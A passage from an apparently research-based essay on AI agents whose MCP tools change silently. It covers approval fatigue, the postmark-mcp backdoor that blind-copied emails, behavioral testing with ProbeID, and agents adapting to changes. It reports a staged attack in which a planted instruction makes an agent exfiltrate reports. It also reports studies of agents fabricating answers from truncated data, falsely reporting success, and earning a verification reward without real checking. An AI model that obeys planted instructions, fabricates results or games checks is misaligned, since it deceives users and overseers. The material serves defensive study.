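Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task with ordinary permission prompts, then replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check that Anthropic promotes in the article as a replacement for most prompts blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects,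 but that doesn't easily explain the decline within a session.

Reports from real use also suggest fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. It also cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task.

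These studies concern prompts about individual actions, which are much more frequent than prompts about changed tools. People may pay more attention to rarer prompts. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 percent of permission requests, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Ameur and colleagues did not test their rule on users, and they expect even 645 prompts over 21 months to encourage rubber-stamping.

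The content of the prompt probably matters as much as the number of prompts. "This tool can now choose which shell runs your commands" tells the user the consequence of the change, while "This tool has changed" gives them nothing to judge. SchemaCaps can provide the more specific message because it identifies which argument widened, which a hash alone cannot do.

### Changed behavior behind an identical schema

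Ameur and colleagues also staged attacks against each rule. A script took the agent's place and followed a planted instruction to send reports to an outside address. Pinning and the default form of SchemaCaps blocked every attack that required a wider schema. When the server changed its behavior but not the schema, the attack succeeded under every rule.

Each rule relies on comparing an old definition with a new one, and in this attack the two are the same. The comparison does not include the code behind the tool, so a better way of comparing schemas would not help. Ameur and colleagues prove formally that repeated updates cannot add authority without a new approval, but to extend the proof to the tool's effects, they must assume that the server does no more than its arguments permit.

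*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways a tool can change, including replaced descriptions, hidden code behind the same interface, compromised dependencies and traffic redirected to an attacker's server. Of these, only replacing the description is certain to change the tool's definition.

### One added line in postmark-mcp

In September 2025, researchers at the security company Koi found a real case in `postmark-mcp`, a package on the JavaScript registry npm that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark had no part in the package and had not yet published its own MCP server on npm. The first 15 versions contained no backdoor, but version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to September 17, began sending blind copies of users' emails to an outside address.

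The postmark-mcp package had been on npm for two days when it turned malicious, though Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" first. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to September 15 and the last, 1.0.18, to September 17. The Hacker News reported 1,643 total downloads.

Snyk, another security company, published the full code of version 1.0.18. The only notable difference from the harmless version 1.0.15 was that the code now set a blind-copy address. The schema of the `sendEmail` tool lists the recipient, the subject, the text and some optional fields, but no blind copy. After sending, the tool returns "Email sent successfully!" with a message number, the recipient and the subject. The server still reports its version to the client as 1.0.0.

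The published code therefore confirms that neither the agent nor a user approving each email could have seen the extra address in the call or the reply. By Snyk's account, the tool's definition did not change, so its hash would have matched and SchemaCaps would have kept the approval. The code also shows that in version 1.0.18 a separate tool for sending emails from a template did not add the blind copy, so Koi's account is wrong that the package copied every email.

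The evidence was outside the tool, in the email logs that Postmark told affected users to check. OSV published a malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on September 26, so a client that consulted such records could have blocked the package nine days after the malicious release.

Stricter approval, covering the server's version as well as its tools, would have helped sooner. Invariant Labs had advised clients to pin both, and a user who had pinned the package at 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless code. In the sample of 604 releases, approving each new release would have taken 565 decisions, fewer than SchemaCaps required, although each decision would have covered a whole server instead of one tool. But the prompt would have shown only that 1.0.15 had become 1.0.16, and the user would have had to read the code to find the added line. When the server runs on its publisher's machines, the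 client has no package to pin and can detect a hidden change only from how the tool behaves.

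## The view that a tool's behavior should be tested before it is trusted

One test would have exposed the reversed priority scale. A tester who gave a sample task priority 1 and read the task back would have found "Low", where Monday's version stored "Highest". People who favor testing argue that only a tool's behavior shows what it does. They want someone to record how a trusted version responds and compare the running version with that record before an agent relies on it.

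In *MCP Servers Change Under You*, Dubey (2026) argues that businesses should pin, test and keep monitoring MCP servers, as they would any other outside software they depend on. Dubey runs a WordPress agency that relies on MCP servers for publishing, customer support and client records, and gives this advice after six incidents, including missing tools and wrong results.

### Contract testing and differential testing

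Programmers had two methods for this long before AI agents. One is consumer-driven contract testing, in which the developers of each calling program write down the calls it makes and the replies it needs. The service's developers then run these examples against every new version before releasing it. A contract for the task service might require that a task set to priority 1 reads "Highest" afterwards. The Tuesday version would have failed that test before release, when its developers could still have renamed the tool or warned their users.

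Because the callers write the contract, it can cover behavior that the publisher never promised, such as the order of search results. But writing it requires knowing what the caller relies on. This is harder to determine for an agent than for a program whose calls a programmer can list, because the agent chooses its calls as it works and may have picked up a habit from earlier notes. The developers of a public MCP server also do not know many of its users, and those users cannot make them run a test.

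Differential testing sends the same inputs to two versions of a tool and looks for different outputs. The old version supplies the expected answers, so the tester needs no list of requirements. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1998 paper by William McKeeman and describes Diffy, a tool from Twitter that compares a new version with two copies of the old one. If the two old copies give different outputs, for example for the time of a request, Diffy treats that difference as noise.

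A differential test flags any difference between the old and new versions of a tool, so it flags bug fixes as well as new bugs. It also needs the old version's responses for comparison. Customers of a hosted service have to save these in advance, because they lose access to the old version as soon as the publisher replaces it.

### How ProbeID works

ProbeID, released in October 2026, applies this idea to MCP tools. Chen and colleagues designed it for a registry in which impostor tools copy a trusted tool's description and schema but behave differently. It can also check a single tool that has kept its name, which is the case relevant to outdated beliefs.

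The process starts while the tool is still trusted. A program reads the schema and generates probes, which are test calls with permitted arguments. It tries values at the edges of each range, the options in each list, and calls with and without the optional fields. It stores each probe with the tool's response in a probe bank, which held up to 512 entries per tool in the main experiments. When an agent later wants to use the tool, ProbeID sends the tool a secret random selection from the bank, so a dishonest server cannot prepare correct answers to a known set of probes.

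Two responses from the same tool can differ in ways that don't matter, so ProbeID cleans them before comparing them. It removes twelve fields that normally vary, including `timestamp`, `request_id` and `date`, puts the remaining fields in a fixed order, and rounds decimals to six places. When Chen and colleagues added varying fields that were not on the list, a test for exact equality picked the right tool out of five in only 8 percent of cases. Removing a field also hides any real change in it. If a calendar tool returned the day of a meeting in a field named `date`, a version that moved every meeting by a day could pass the comparison.

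ProbeID then gives each pair of responses a distance from 0 to 1. Two single values have distance 0 if they are equal and 1 otherwise. For a response with several fields, the distance is the average over the fields, and a missing field counts as 1. If a unit converter returns five fields and only the converted number is wrong, the distance is 0.2. ProbeID also compares whether the calls succeeded and how they changed stored data, where the tester can observe this. The tool's overall distance from the reference is the average over all the probes.

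Averaging over fields makes the comparison tolerant of small variations, but it also makes real errors look small. When one field was wrong in a response of forty records, the distance was only 0.002. A test for exact equality would count the same response as completely different.

Finally, ProbeID chooses the candidate with the smallest distance from the reference. It abstains if that distance is too large, or if the two nearest candidates are too close together to separate. If there is only one candidate, ProbeID checks only whether its distance from the reference is small enough.

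### How many probes are enough

Chen and colleagues prove that the nearest candidate is a correct one with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > (2/γ²) log(2(n+k)/δ)

Here m is the number of probes sent to each candidate, n is the number of tools originally in the registry, k is the number of impostors added to it, δ is the chance of error the user accepts, and log is the natural logarithm. On average over all possible probes, every wrong candidate is further from the reference than the right tool by at least the margin γ.

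The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples. For one candidate, the measured distance misses the true average by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2mε²). For n+k candidates, the probability that at least one misses by that much is at most n+k times this bound. Setting the larger bound equal to δ gives the error ε that m probes allow. If ε is less than γ/2, then with probability at least 1−δ, the right tool's measured distance falls below the midpoint between its true average and the nearest impostor's, and every impostor's measured distance falls above that midpoint. Solving ε < γ/2 for m gives the formula.

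With nine candidates and δ = 0.05, 2(n+k)/δ is 360, whose natural logarithm is about 5.89. If the margin γ is 0.5, the factor 2/γ² is 8, and the formula requires more than 8 × 5.89 ≈ 47.1 probes, so 48 are enough. If the margin is 0.1, the factor is 200, and the formula requires 1,178 probes.

| Candidates | Probes each, γ = 0.5 | Probes each, γ = 0.2 | Probes each, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 185 | 738 |
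| 9 | 48 | 295 | 1,178 |
| 90 | 66 | 410 | 1,638 |

Testing ten times as many candidates increases the number of probes needed by less than 50%, but each probe has to be run on every candidate, so the total number of calls still grows about fourteenfold. A subtler change that is five times harder to detect requires 25 times as many probes.

The row for one candidate applies to a tool that has kept its name. In that case, the formula gives how many probes are enough for ProbeID to refuse a changed tool at least 95 percent of the time. With a full bank of 512 probes, the guarantee covers margins above 0.12.

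Nobody knows γ in advance, because nobody knows how an unannounced change will show up. A tester can therefore use the formula to work out how large a change a given number of probes will reliably detect, but not whether a smaller change has occurred. The formula also assumes that the probes are a random sample of the inputs that matter and that one probe does not affect the response to the next.

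### ProbeID in use

In a test with saved responses from real web services, ProbeID found the right tool among eight impostors with identical descriptions in 95.6 percent of 450 cases, using at most twelve probes. Methods that search by description succeeded 11 percent of the time, the same rate as guessing, and pinning the definition's hash did no better. A simple test for exact equality matched ProbeID's score, and a language model that read the responses came close. The result is therefore good evidence for comparing behavior, but not for ProbeID's particular way of measuring distance.

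That score also comes from forcing ProbeID to choose every time. When Chen and colleagues applied the margins their theory requires, ProbeID settled only 15 percent of the cases within twelve probes, though it got all of those right.

Their experiment with an agent is closer to real use. They took 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use live MCP servers. The tasks involved servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical formulas and scientific computing. In half the runs, they replaced the programs behind these servers with altered versions with the same names and definitions. To find wrong values, they repeated the agent's calls on the original servers and compared the results.

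Without ProbeID, 93 of the 1,476 calls that could be compared returned a wrong value, and 15 of the 16 tasks received at least one. With ProbeID checking the tools, 20 of 1,159 calls returned a wrong value, and 9 tasks received at least one. ProbeID refused 102 calls to altered servers and none to the originals. The number of affected tasks was the same in all three repetitions. Task success on the benchmark was 100 percent in every condition, so a company that watched only that measure would have seen no problem.

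ProbeID's protection took more than 126,000 calls in the run with altered servers, compared with the agent's 1,323. Exact equality with at most 32 probes per check did as well with about 8,400 probe calls, leaving 8 tasks affected. Exact equality suited the tools in this experiment because they always returned the same output for the same input, whereas a weather service's output for the same query changes over time.

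Chen and colleagues then set their rules in advance and tested 38 read-only tools from eight other servers. ProbeID refused every altered tool whose margin was above 0.2. When an alteration affected only one input in twenty, it accepted 14 of 22 tools running on the researchers' own machine, even with 512 probes. A stricter rule, which they added after seeing these results, refused all 14, but with the same measure of distance it also refused every legitimate update that changed an answer.

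Those last refusals are useful for an agent with old notes, because its beliefs usually become outdated through well-meant updates, though someone looking for impostors would call them false alarms. The developers who reversed the priority scale, for example, were not attackers. But a refusal only stops the call. Somebody still has to find out what the tool does now and record a new reference, and, like a new approval, that does not correct the agent's old notes.

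### What probes miss

ProbeID can compare only what a tester can observe. It would probably have missed the backdoor in `postmark-mcp`, because the tool's replies did not show the extra recipient.

For the same reason, a test of the reversed priority scale has to include reading the task back. Chen and colleagues tested this approach with a small data store whose altered version silently ignored attempts to overwrite existing values. Probes that updated a value and then read it back exposed the altered version in all 30 trials.

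When probes don't trigger the altered behavior, they can miss a change that would otherwise show in a tool's responses. All 20 of the wrong values that got past ProbeID in the agent experiment came from two tools. One calculated the determinant of a stored matrix, which the caller identified by name. The probes used invented names, so the original and altered versions both responded that no such matrix existed. The other tool converted batches of measurements. Its arguments were so deeply nested that the generator produced only seven different probes, and none used a conversion that the researchers had altered. Both altered tools were at distance 0 from the reference, so sending the same probes again would not have helped.

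Random probes can miss a change even when they are capable of reaching it. If a change affects a share φ of the possible inputs, m independent random probes all miss it with probability (1 − φ)^m. For a change that affects 1 percent of inputs, 32 probes all miss it 72 percent of the time.

Tools that remember earlier calls cause the opposite problem, because they can fail the test without having changed. Chen and colleagues used a counter that added 1 at each call and returned the total. The total had risen by the time they repeated their probes, so the genuine counter was at the maximum distance from its own reference. ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials, but it chose correctly every time when the researchers started a fresh copy of the server for each set of probes. A customer of a hosted service may not have a fresh copy, and probing the live service could change real data.

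Every comparison also depends on the reference. If the tool was already malicious when its responses were recorded, ProbeID will accept the malicious behavior and reject a corrected version. Even if everyone is honest, the reference can be too recent to reveal an outdated belief. Suppose an agent writes its notes on Monday, the tool's scale changes on Tuesday, and an administrator records the reference on Wednesday. The tool will then pass every check, although the agent's notes are wrong.

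### Why the choice of inputs matters

A tester who knows what changed does not have to rely on random probes. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a November study by a different group, measured how much this knowledge helps. It examined programs that a language model repairs after an update to the software they run on. The 73 tasks covered 60 documented changes, many of them silent, in the programming language Python, the JavaScript platform Node.js and the database SQLite.

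For each task, the researchers prepared a set of possible repairs built from short pieces of code. They ran every repair on the new software and used hidden tests to find the correct ones. They then determined which repairs a simpler test would have approved for use. That test ran each repair on typical inputs, checked the stated requirements, and used the old program's output on the old software as the expected results.

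Tests with typical inputs let through 41.0 percent of the wrong repairs. The researchers then added one edge input, written from the release notes to exercise the documented change. That share fell to 6.5 percent, and the test still blocked only 1 percent of the correct repairs. On tasks built after the researchers first noticed the effect, the share of wrong repairs let through also fell, from 47.1 to 6.1 percent.

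One of the changes affects Python's `sum` function. Older versions round after each addition when they sum floating-point numbers. Python 3.12 corrects for the rounding errors, so its totals are more accurate. That is a problem for a program that compares new totals with ones stored in a ledger, because the two may no longer match.

Made-up amounts show why a typical test misses the difference between the versions. Payments of 0.5 and 0.25 add up to 0.75 in both, because a computer can store these numbers exactly. Ten payments of 0.1 add up to 0.9999999999999999 in the old version and 1.0 in the new one, so the new total would not match a ledger that contains the old one. The unrepaired program would pass a test with the first two payments but fail one with the ten, and so would a wrong repair that switched to `math.fsum`, another accurate way of adding. Only a repair that rounds at each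 step, as the old version did, would pass both tests. In the study, the unrepaired program passed on typical inputs and failed on the edge input, and only one of the six possible programs was correct.

The researchers wrote both the edge inputs and the hidden tests, which might have made the edge inputs unusually effective. They therefore gave the release notes to GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model that could see neither the programs nor the hidden tests. With up to three of the model's inputs per task, the test released 7.0 percent of the wrong repairs, or 9.0 percent when three inputs identical to hidden ones were excluded. Inputs from two smaller open-weight models did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

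The model supplied test inputs and marked those for which it thought the old result was still required. Using only the marked inputs made the test worse. The share of wrong repairs released rose to 15.7 percent, because the model had tended to exclude the inputs that revealed the change.

### Harder cases

The figure of 41.0 percent depends on which wrong repairs were among the candidates. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues added more candidate repairs, typical inputs released only 27.8 percent, since most of the added repairs were obviously wrong. They then added 233 pieces of code chosen to give the old result on typical inputs. As intended, typical inputs released 99 percent of the wrong programs made with these pieces. The edge input still released 16.8 percent, averaged over the tasks.

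The programs that survived were wrong in only part of the range that the change affected. For example, some used a slightly wrong limit, and the edge input did not fall between that limit and the right one. More varied inputs helped. Of 297 such programs, 31 passed the edge input and 24 passed the model's inputs, but only 10 passed both.

The researchers also let models write whole programs instead of choosing from a menu. They looked at the programs that were wrong but ran without an error on a typical input.

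| Model | Wrong programs passing typical inputs | Wrong programs also passing the edge input |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna wrote the fewest wrong programs, 23 of the 199 that ran, but its wrong programs were the hardest to catch. The percentages are rough because there were so few cases, and the study included no flagship model. Still, a capable model may avoid the mistakes that a simple test detects and make mainly those that the test misses.

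The models also wrote their own test cases, but these were unreliable because the models often predicted the expected results wrongly. Tests by gpt-oss-20b rejected 61 of its 94 correct programs, and tests by GPT-5.6-luna rejected 23 of 176. Results recorded from the old version avoid this problem, so it is worth saving them while that version is still available.

The study covered programming languages and a database, and makes no claim about web services. Its edge inputs came from release notes, which poses a further difficulty for agents' tools. If a publisher changes a tool without documenting the change, the tester has no hint about where to look and has to fall back on typical inputs or random probes. Testers therefore still need the publisher's account of a change, since a single sentence in a changelog can be more useful than hundreds of probes.

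### How long a test result stays valid

A belief about a tool can become outdated even if it came from a test. *The claim was true when I wrote it* (Ward, 2026) describes how this happened with Jira, a task-tracking system that agents can reach through a server run by its maker, Atlassian. Ward wanted an agent to fetch only a few fields of each Jira record, because the full records were long and expensive to process. On July 6, 2026, Ward made three calls with different filters and received identical responses. Ward concluded that the server ignored the filters and wrote this into the instructions for two agents.

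Other users had found the same thing in May and June and posted their results on Atlassian's public issue tracker. But on June 26, ten days before Ward's test, an Atlassian engineer had closed that discussion, saying the `fields` filter now worked. Ward learned this three weeks after writing the instructions. Nothing in Ward's files had changed in the meantime, and the server had no version number to check, only a "v1" in its address.

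On July 28, Ward tested the filter properly by sending the same request with and without it. Without the filter, a record had 13 fields. With a filter for two fields, it had six, including the long description that made the records large, and the response was only 19 percent smaller. The claim in the agents' instructions was wrong, and so was the engineer's statement that callers would get only the fields they asked for.

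Ward cannot explain why the test on July 6 still showed the old behavior. The fix may not have reached that account yet, the call may have been faulty, or the agents may have been using an older connection that Atlassian was retiring. Only one of the three calls had varied the `fields` filter, so the problem was partly that the test was weak, not only that its result became outdated. The result went into the instructions as a permanent fact about the server. A note with the date and the exact calls would have made it easier to see how little the test had covered and to run it again.

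Testing a tool does not establish how long its behavior will stay the same. In Chen and Zhang's study, 7 of 59 published tools changed their responses within eleven weeks while their version numbers stayed the same. With weekly tests, an agent could rely on an outdated result for up to a week after such a change, which may be acceptable for a documentation search but not for a payment.

ProbeID proposes testing a tool again whenever the agent selects it. A check with 512 probes took less than a second for programs on the same machine, but even 96 probes took about four minutes for a public weather service. Chen and colleagues also describe a version that stops as soon as the evidence is clear. It rejected thoroughly altered local tools after 8 probes on average, but needed 128 to accept unchanged ones. Most checks are of unchanged tools, so stopping early saves the fewest probes in the most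 common case.

Even a test made just before the call does not guarantee that the tool will behave the same way during the call. The service may change between the two, or the call may reach a machine that runs a different version, like the eighth server at Knight Capital.

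## The view that agents should check their results and adapt

The other remedies work only if somebody anticipates the change. The publisher has to write it down, the client has to pin the part of the tool that changes, or a tester has to choose an input that reveals it. People who want agents to check their results argue that nobody will anticipate every change. The agent takes part in every call and has the user's request in its context, so they want it to notice when a result doesn't fit the request and revise its plan.

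*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents that type commands into a terminal should check their results and adapt. Users increasingly give such agents a goal and leave the method to them. The agent's plan then depends on assumptions the user never mentioned, such as that a folder is writable or that a command behaves as usual. Often the agent can test these assumptions only by acting on them.

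### From a failed assumption to a revised plan

Singh and colleagues break adaptation into stages. In the example of the reversed priority scale, the agent first needs evidence of the change, which it can get by reading the task back and seeing "Low". It must then recognize that this conflicts with the request for the highest priority, and diagnose the cause, which is that 4 is now the top of the scale. Finally, it must revise the call by sending a 4 and verify the repair by reading the task again.

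An agent can fail to adapt fully at any stage. If it mistakes "Low" for a temporary glitch, it will send 1 again. If it corrects the task but not its memory file, it may make the same mistake in the next session.

### Reading back what the tool stored

A tool's reply can differ from its effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calls these the response channel and the effect channel. A read-back is a separate, read-only call that checks the effect without relying on the reply.

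The check needs a postcondition, which is a statement about the stored data that is true only if the call did everything it should have done. For the calendar example, the title, start time, duration and guest list must all match the request. Checking only that the meeting exists would miss the lost participants. After the write, the agent reads the data and judges the postcondition true, false or unknown. The result can be unknown because some services take a while to show an update, so a read just after the write may return old data. When the result is unknown, the agent has to wait and read again.

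Mansoor and colleagues point out that a program cannot work out the postcondition from the call alone, so somebody has to write one for each kind of task. A language model can partly make up for this by deriving the postcondition from the user's request.

Reading a value back can miss an error if the agent relies on the same outdated belief for both the write and the check. Suppose an agent believes that 1 is the highest priority, but the task service now treats it as the lowest. The agent writes a 1 and reads back a 1, but the task is at the bottom of the list. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) includes "a read returns the write" in a list of checks that every correct service must pass, though it does not test this one. A service with a reversed scale passes it too. The agent needs evidence that doesn't depend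 on its belief about the scale, such as the priority in words, the task's position in a list sorted by urgency, or the number on another task that the user has marked as urgent in the app.

Mansoor and colleagues' program would also miss the reversed scale, because it accepts any reply that reports success and checks the stored data only after an ambiguous reply. They designed it for network timeouts, which leave an agent unsure whether a call went through. If the data show no effect, the program repeats the call. That makes sense when a call was lost, but when its meaning has changed, repeating it would only store "Low" again. To catch silent changes, an agent also has to check the stored data after replies that report success, and reconsider the call if the data don't match what it intended.

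Checking the actual state after a tool call corrects false reports. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which the tool's reply misstated the outcome. The check removed about 28 incorrect final claims per 100 runs, over 144 matched pairs. When a call had several effects and only some of them had happened, it removed about 52 per 100, though over only 27 pairs. The check did not help a GPT model, because that model already reported outcomes cautiously.

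### When a faulty result looks normal

Unless a rule requires an agent to read back its results, it will do so only if something seems wrong. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a Carnegie Mellon University study of how agents react to faulty tools, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. They injected nine kinds of fault, including denied permissions, timeouts and truncated results, and gave every task an alternative route to the answer.

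In 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents answered correctly 45.6 percent of the time. In 37.1 percent of runs, they reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. In the other 17.3 percent, they fabricated an answer, meaning they stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

How often agents fabricated an answer depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. When the computer denied permission to read a file, agents fabricated an answer in 15.3 percent of runs and failed honestly in 78.1 percent. When a tool returned only part of the data, they fabricated an answer in 38.3 percent. One agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

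Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data at first contact and builds its answer on them. When a tool returned truncated or garbled data, the agent repeated the call more than once in only 9 percent of runs. Removing the agent's written reasoning raised the fabrication rate from 17.3 to 25.6 percent. An instruction never to invent values lowered the overall rate to 13.7 percent but did not help with truncated data, where an agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows does not think it is inventing anything.

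The researchers then added a monitor, a second and stronger model that watches the agent's steps once an error has appeared and can tell it to change course. Before the agent submits its answer, the monitor also runs a series of checks, mostly in ordinary code:

- It looks for the answer's main values in the tools' outputs and objects if none of them appears there.
- If the answer contains no value to check, it asks the agent to restate the result.
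- It recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows that the agent retrieved.
- If these checks raise no objection, a model judges whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

When the monitor objects, the agent can revise its answer once, but the monitor does not block the answer. This matters because monitors make mistakes. An earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, objected 118 times, including 39 times to correct answers and 46 times to wrong ones.

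The monitor raised correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 percent and cut fabricated ones from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. The checks in code alone gave 54.7 and 13.4 percent. But on truncated data, the full monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. It did not act in 224 of those 324 runs, because only an error triggers it and a truncated result contains none. Recalculating the revenue wouldn't reveal the missing rows either, because half the rows would give $32,000 again.

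The study used malfunctions, not new versions of tools, but truncated data look the same as a silent change because both arrive in a normal reply with no error. The monitor therefore helped least in the case closest to acting on an outdated belief.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

Singh and colleagues changed the environment, choosing each change to defeat a plan that had worked. Their program is AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection). GPT-5.5 first attempts a task eight times. The model then examines these runs and lists the assumptions they relied on but the task's instructions do not guarantee. AGNI changes the environment to make one of these assumptions false, while keeping the instructions and final tests the same.

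AGNI keeps an altered task only if the original reference solution fails, an adapted solution passes, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight new attempts. It also checks that the successful runs adapted and that no run cheated. The agents received no notice of the change. On 140 pairs of original and altered tasks from the Endless Terminals collection, every model did worse on the altered versions.

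| Model | Success on original tasks | Success on altered tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

Skill at the original tasks did not reliably predict adaptation. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but scored almost 13 points lower on the altered ones. On two other collections of tasks, scores dropped by an average of 26.0 and 16.5 points.

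These figures do not measure how often real updates cause agents to fail, because AGNI discarded every change that left the old solution working. They may also overstate how well GPT-5.5 adapts, since AGNI discarded any change that this model could not handle in eight attempts. But GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and newer models may adapt better.

In another test, the instructions stated exactly what had changed but not how to respond. Singh and colleagues measured the benefit as the share of the lost success that came back:

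ρ = (P_disclosed − P_altered) / (P_original − P_altered)

ρ is the share of the lost success that disclosure recovers. If success fell from 90 to 60 percent after a change and disclosure raised it to 81 percent, ρ would be 21/30, or 70 percent. The actual average was 71.7 percent, with a range of 59.2 to 82.1 percent across models. This is good evidence for having publishers announce changes, because telling the agent what had changed recovered most of the loss without any new training. But on average, more than a quarter of the loss remained even after the agent was told.

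### Noticing a change without acting on it

Some agents notice that something is wrong but fail to revise their strategy successfully. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change in about 80 percent of their runs on altered tasks. GPT-5.5 successfully revised its strategy in 77.5 percent of runs, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 47.1 percent. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7 percent of its runs, compared with 9.8 percent for GPT-5.5.

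Singh and colleagues describe some cases in which nothing reported an error. In one, the agent had to count the log-file lines that contained words such as "ERROR". AGNI had stored the same text in a different encoding, UTF-16, so an ordinary search returned zero matches. GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes and decoded the files before counting. In another run, the generally stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated its searches and concluded that the words were absent.

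Another task was to restore an updated biography with the version-control program Git. AGNI had turned on a feature that reuses an earlier decision, in this case to keep the old biography. Two runs of Kimi-2.6 read the file, which was in effect a read-back, and recognized the old text. One compared the result with the request and fetched the update from the project's history. The other didn't make that comparison. It accepted Git's report that the conflict was resolved and told the user that the changes were back.

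Dip and colleagues found the same gap between noticing and acting in agents that count database records. In their experiments, a service silently mishandled part of a query, for example by ignoring one of two filters. The client can detect this with extra queries, because the counts of human and non-human samples must add up to the total. Without the check, seven open-weight models gave wrong answers in 74.0 percent of runs. When the client attached a warning to results that failed the check, the rate was still 70.1 percent.

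The agents did better when the instructions allowed them to answer that the count could not be determined. Combined with the warning, this option cut wrong answers to 18.2 percent, though individual models ranged from 0 to 59 percent. When the client withheld the suspect count, only 1.7 percent of answers were wrong. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of computer-aided design agents, found that requiring verification almost eliminated unverified claims of success, although the effect on silent failures alone was marginal.

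These results suggest that the client should enforce a check instead of leaving the agent to decide what a failed check means. But Dip and colleagues' agents mostly avoided errors by giving no count, which is not adaptation and left the user without an answer. The counting check would also miss a reversed priority scale, because urgent and non-urgent tasks add up to all tasks whichever end of the scale is urgent.

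### Training agents on changed tools

Researchers have tried to train agents to adapt since at least 2024, when *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind ProbeID), introduced a method called ToolEVO. The model's prompt described an old version of each tool, while the server ran a version with different names, parameters or reply formats. In training, the model explored many sequences of calls, reflected on errors and wrote the new usage into its prompt after a successful call. The researchers then trained it further on the sequences that had solved the task.

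After ordinary training on tools that never changed, a small model, Llama3-8B, answered 70.2 percent of the easier questions, but only 20.4 percent when the server ran changed tools it had never encountered. Ordinary training had taught it to rely too heavily on the tool usage described in its prompt. With ToolEVO, the same model scored 66.7 percent on the old tools and 61.6 percent on the changed ones. Reflecting on faulty calls helped more than updating the prompt. Without reflection, the score on changed tools fell to 41.7 percent, and without prompt updates it fell to 55.4 percent.

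ToolEVO's server helped the model a lot, however. If the model called a tool that no longer existed, the error message included a recommended replacement. The model could therefore learn to read errors and follow their recommendations, which is useful when a service rejects an old call. But a reversed priority scale produces no error, so to learn about that kind of change, a model needs some other signal that its result was wrong.

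AGNI's tasks provide such a signal in training, because a program tests the final state of the environment whether or not an error has appeared. Singh and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on equal-sized sets of tasks. One set contained only original tasks, and another contained half as many originals plus an altered version of each. They also had the model label every action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

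| Training of Qwen3-8B | Success on original tasks | Success on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Original and altered tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| Original and altered tasks, with labeled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Practice on unchanged tasks made the model more competent but barely helped it adapt. Its success after a change more than doubled when it practiced on altered tasks, without lowering its ordinary performance. The skill carried over only weakly to a harder set of tasks, where success after a change rose from 2.7 to 5.0 percent.

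How often an agent checks its work can be a poor measure of how well it adapts. The researchers added a reward for recovering from a failed command and for verifying the work after the last change. The share of runs with such a final check rose from 49.4 to 87.3 percent, but success on altered tasks barely changed, from 37.9 to 38.0 percent. The reward depended on patterns in the commands, so the model could earn it without checking the right thing. Verifying is therefore not enough if the agent does not know what would count as a wrong result.

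Singh and colleagues note that under some of AGNI's changes, a command runs without any visible error but the resulting files are wrong, which an agent can discover only by explicitly checking them. Their success rates combine these silent changes with changes that cause visible errors. The gains from training show that models can learn to adapt, but the combined rates make it unclear how much of the improvement extends to silent changes.

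### Planning, reflection and memory

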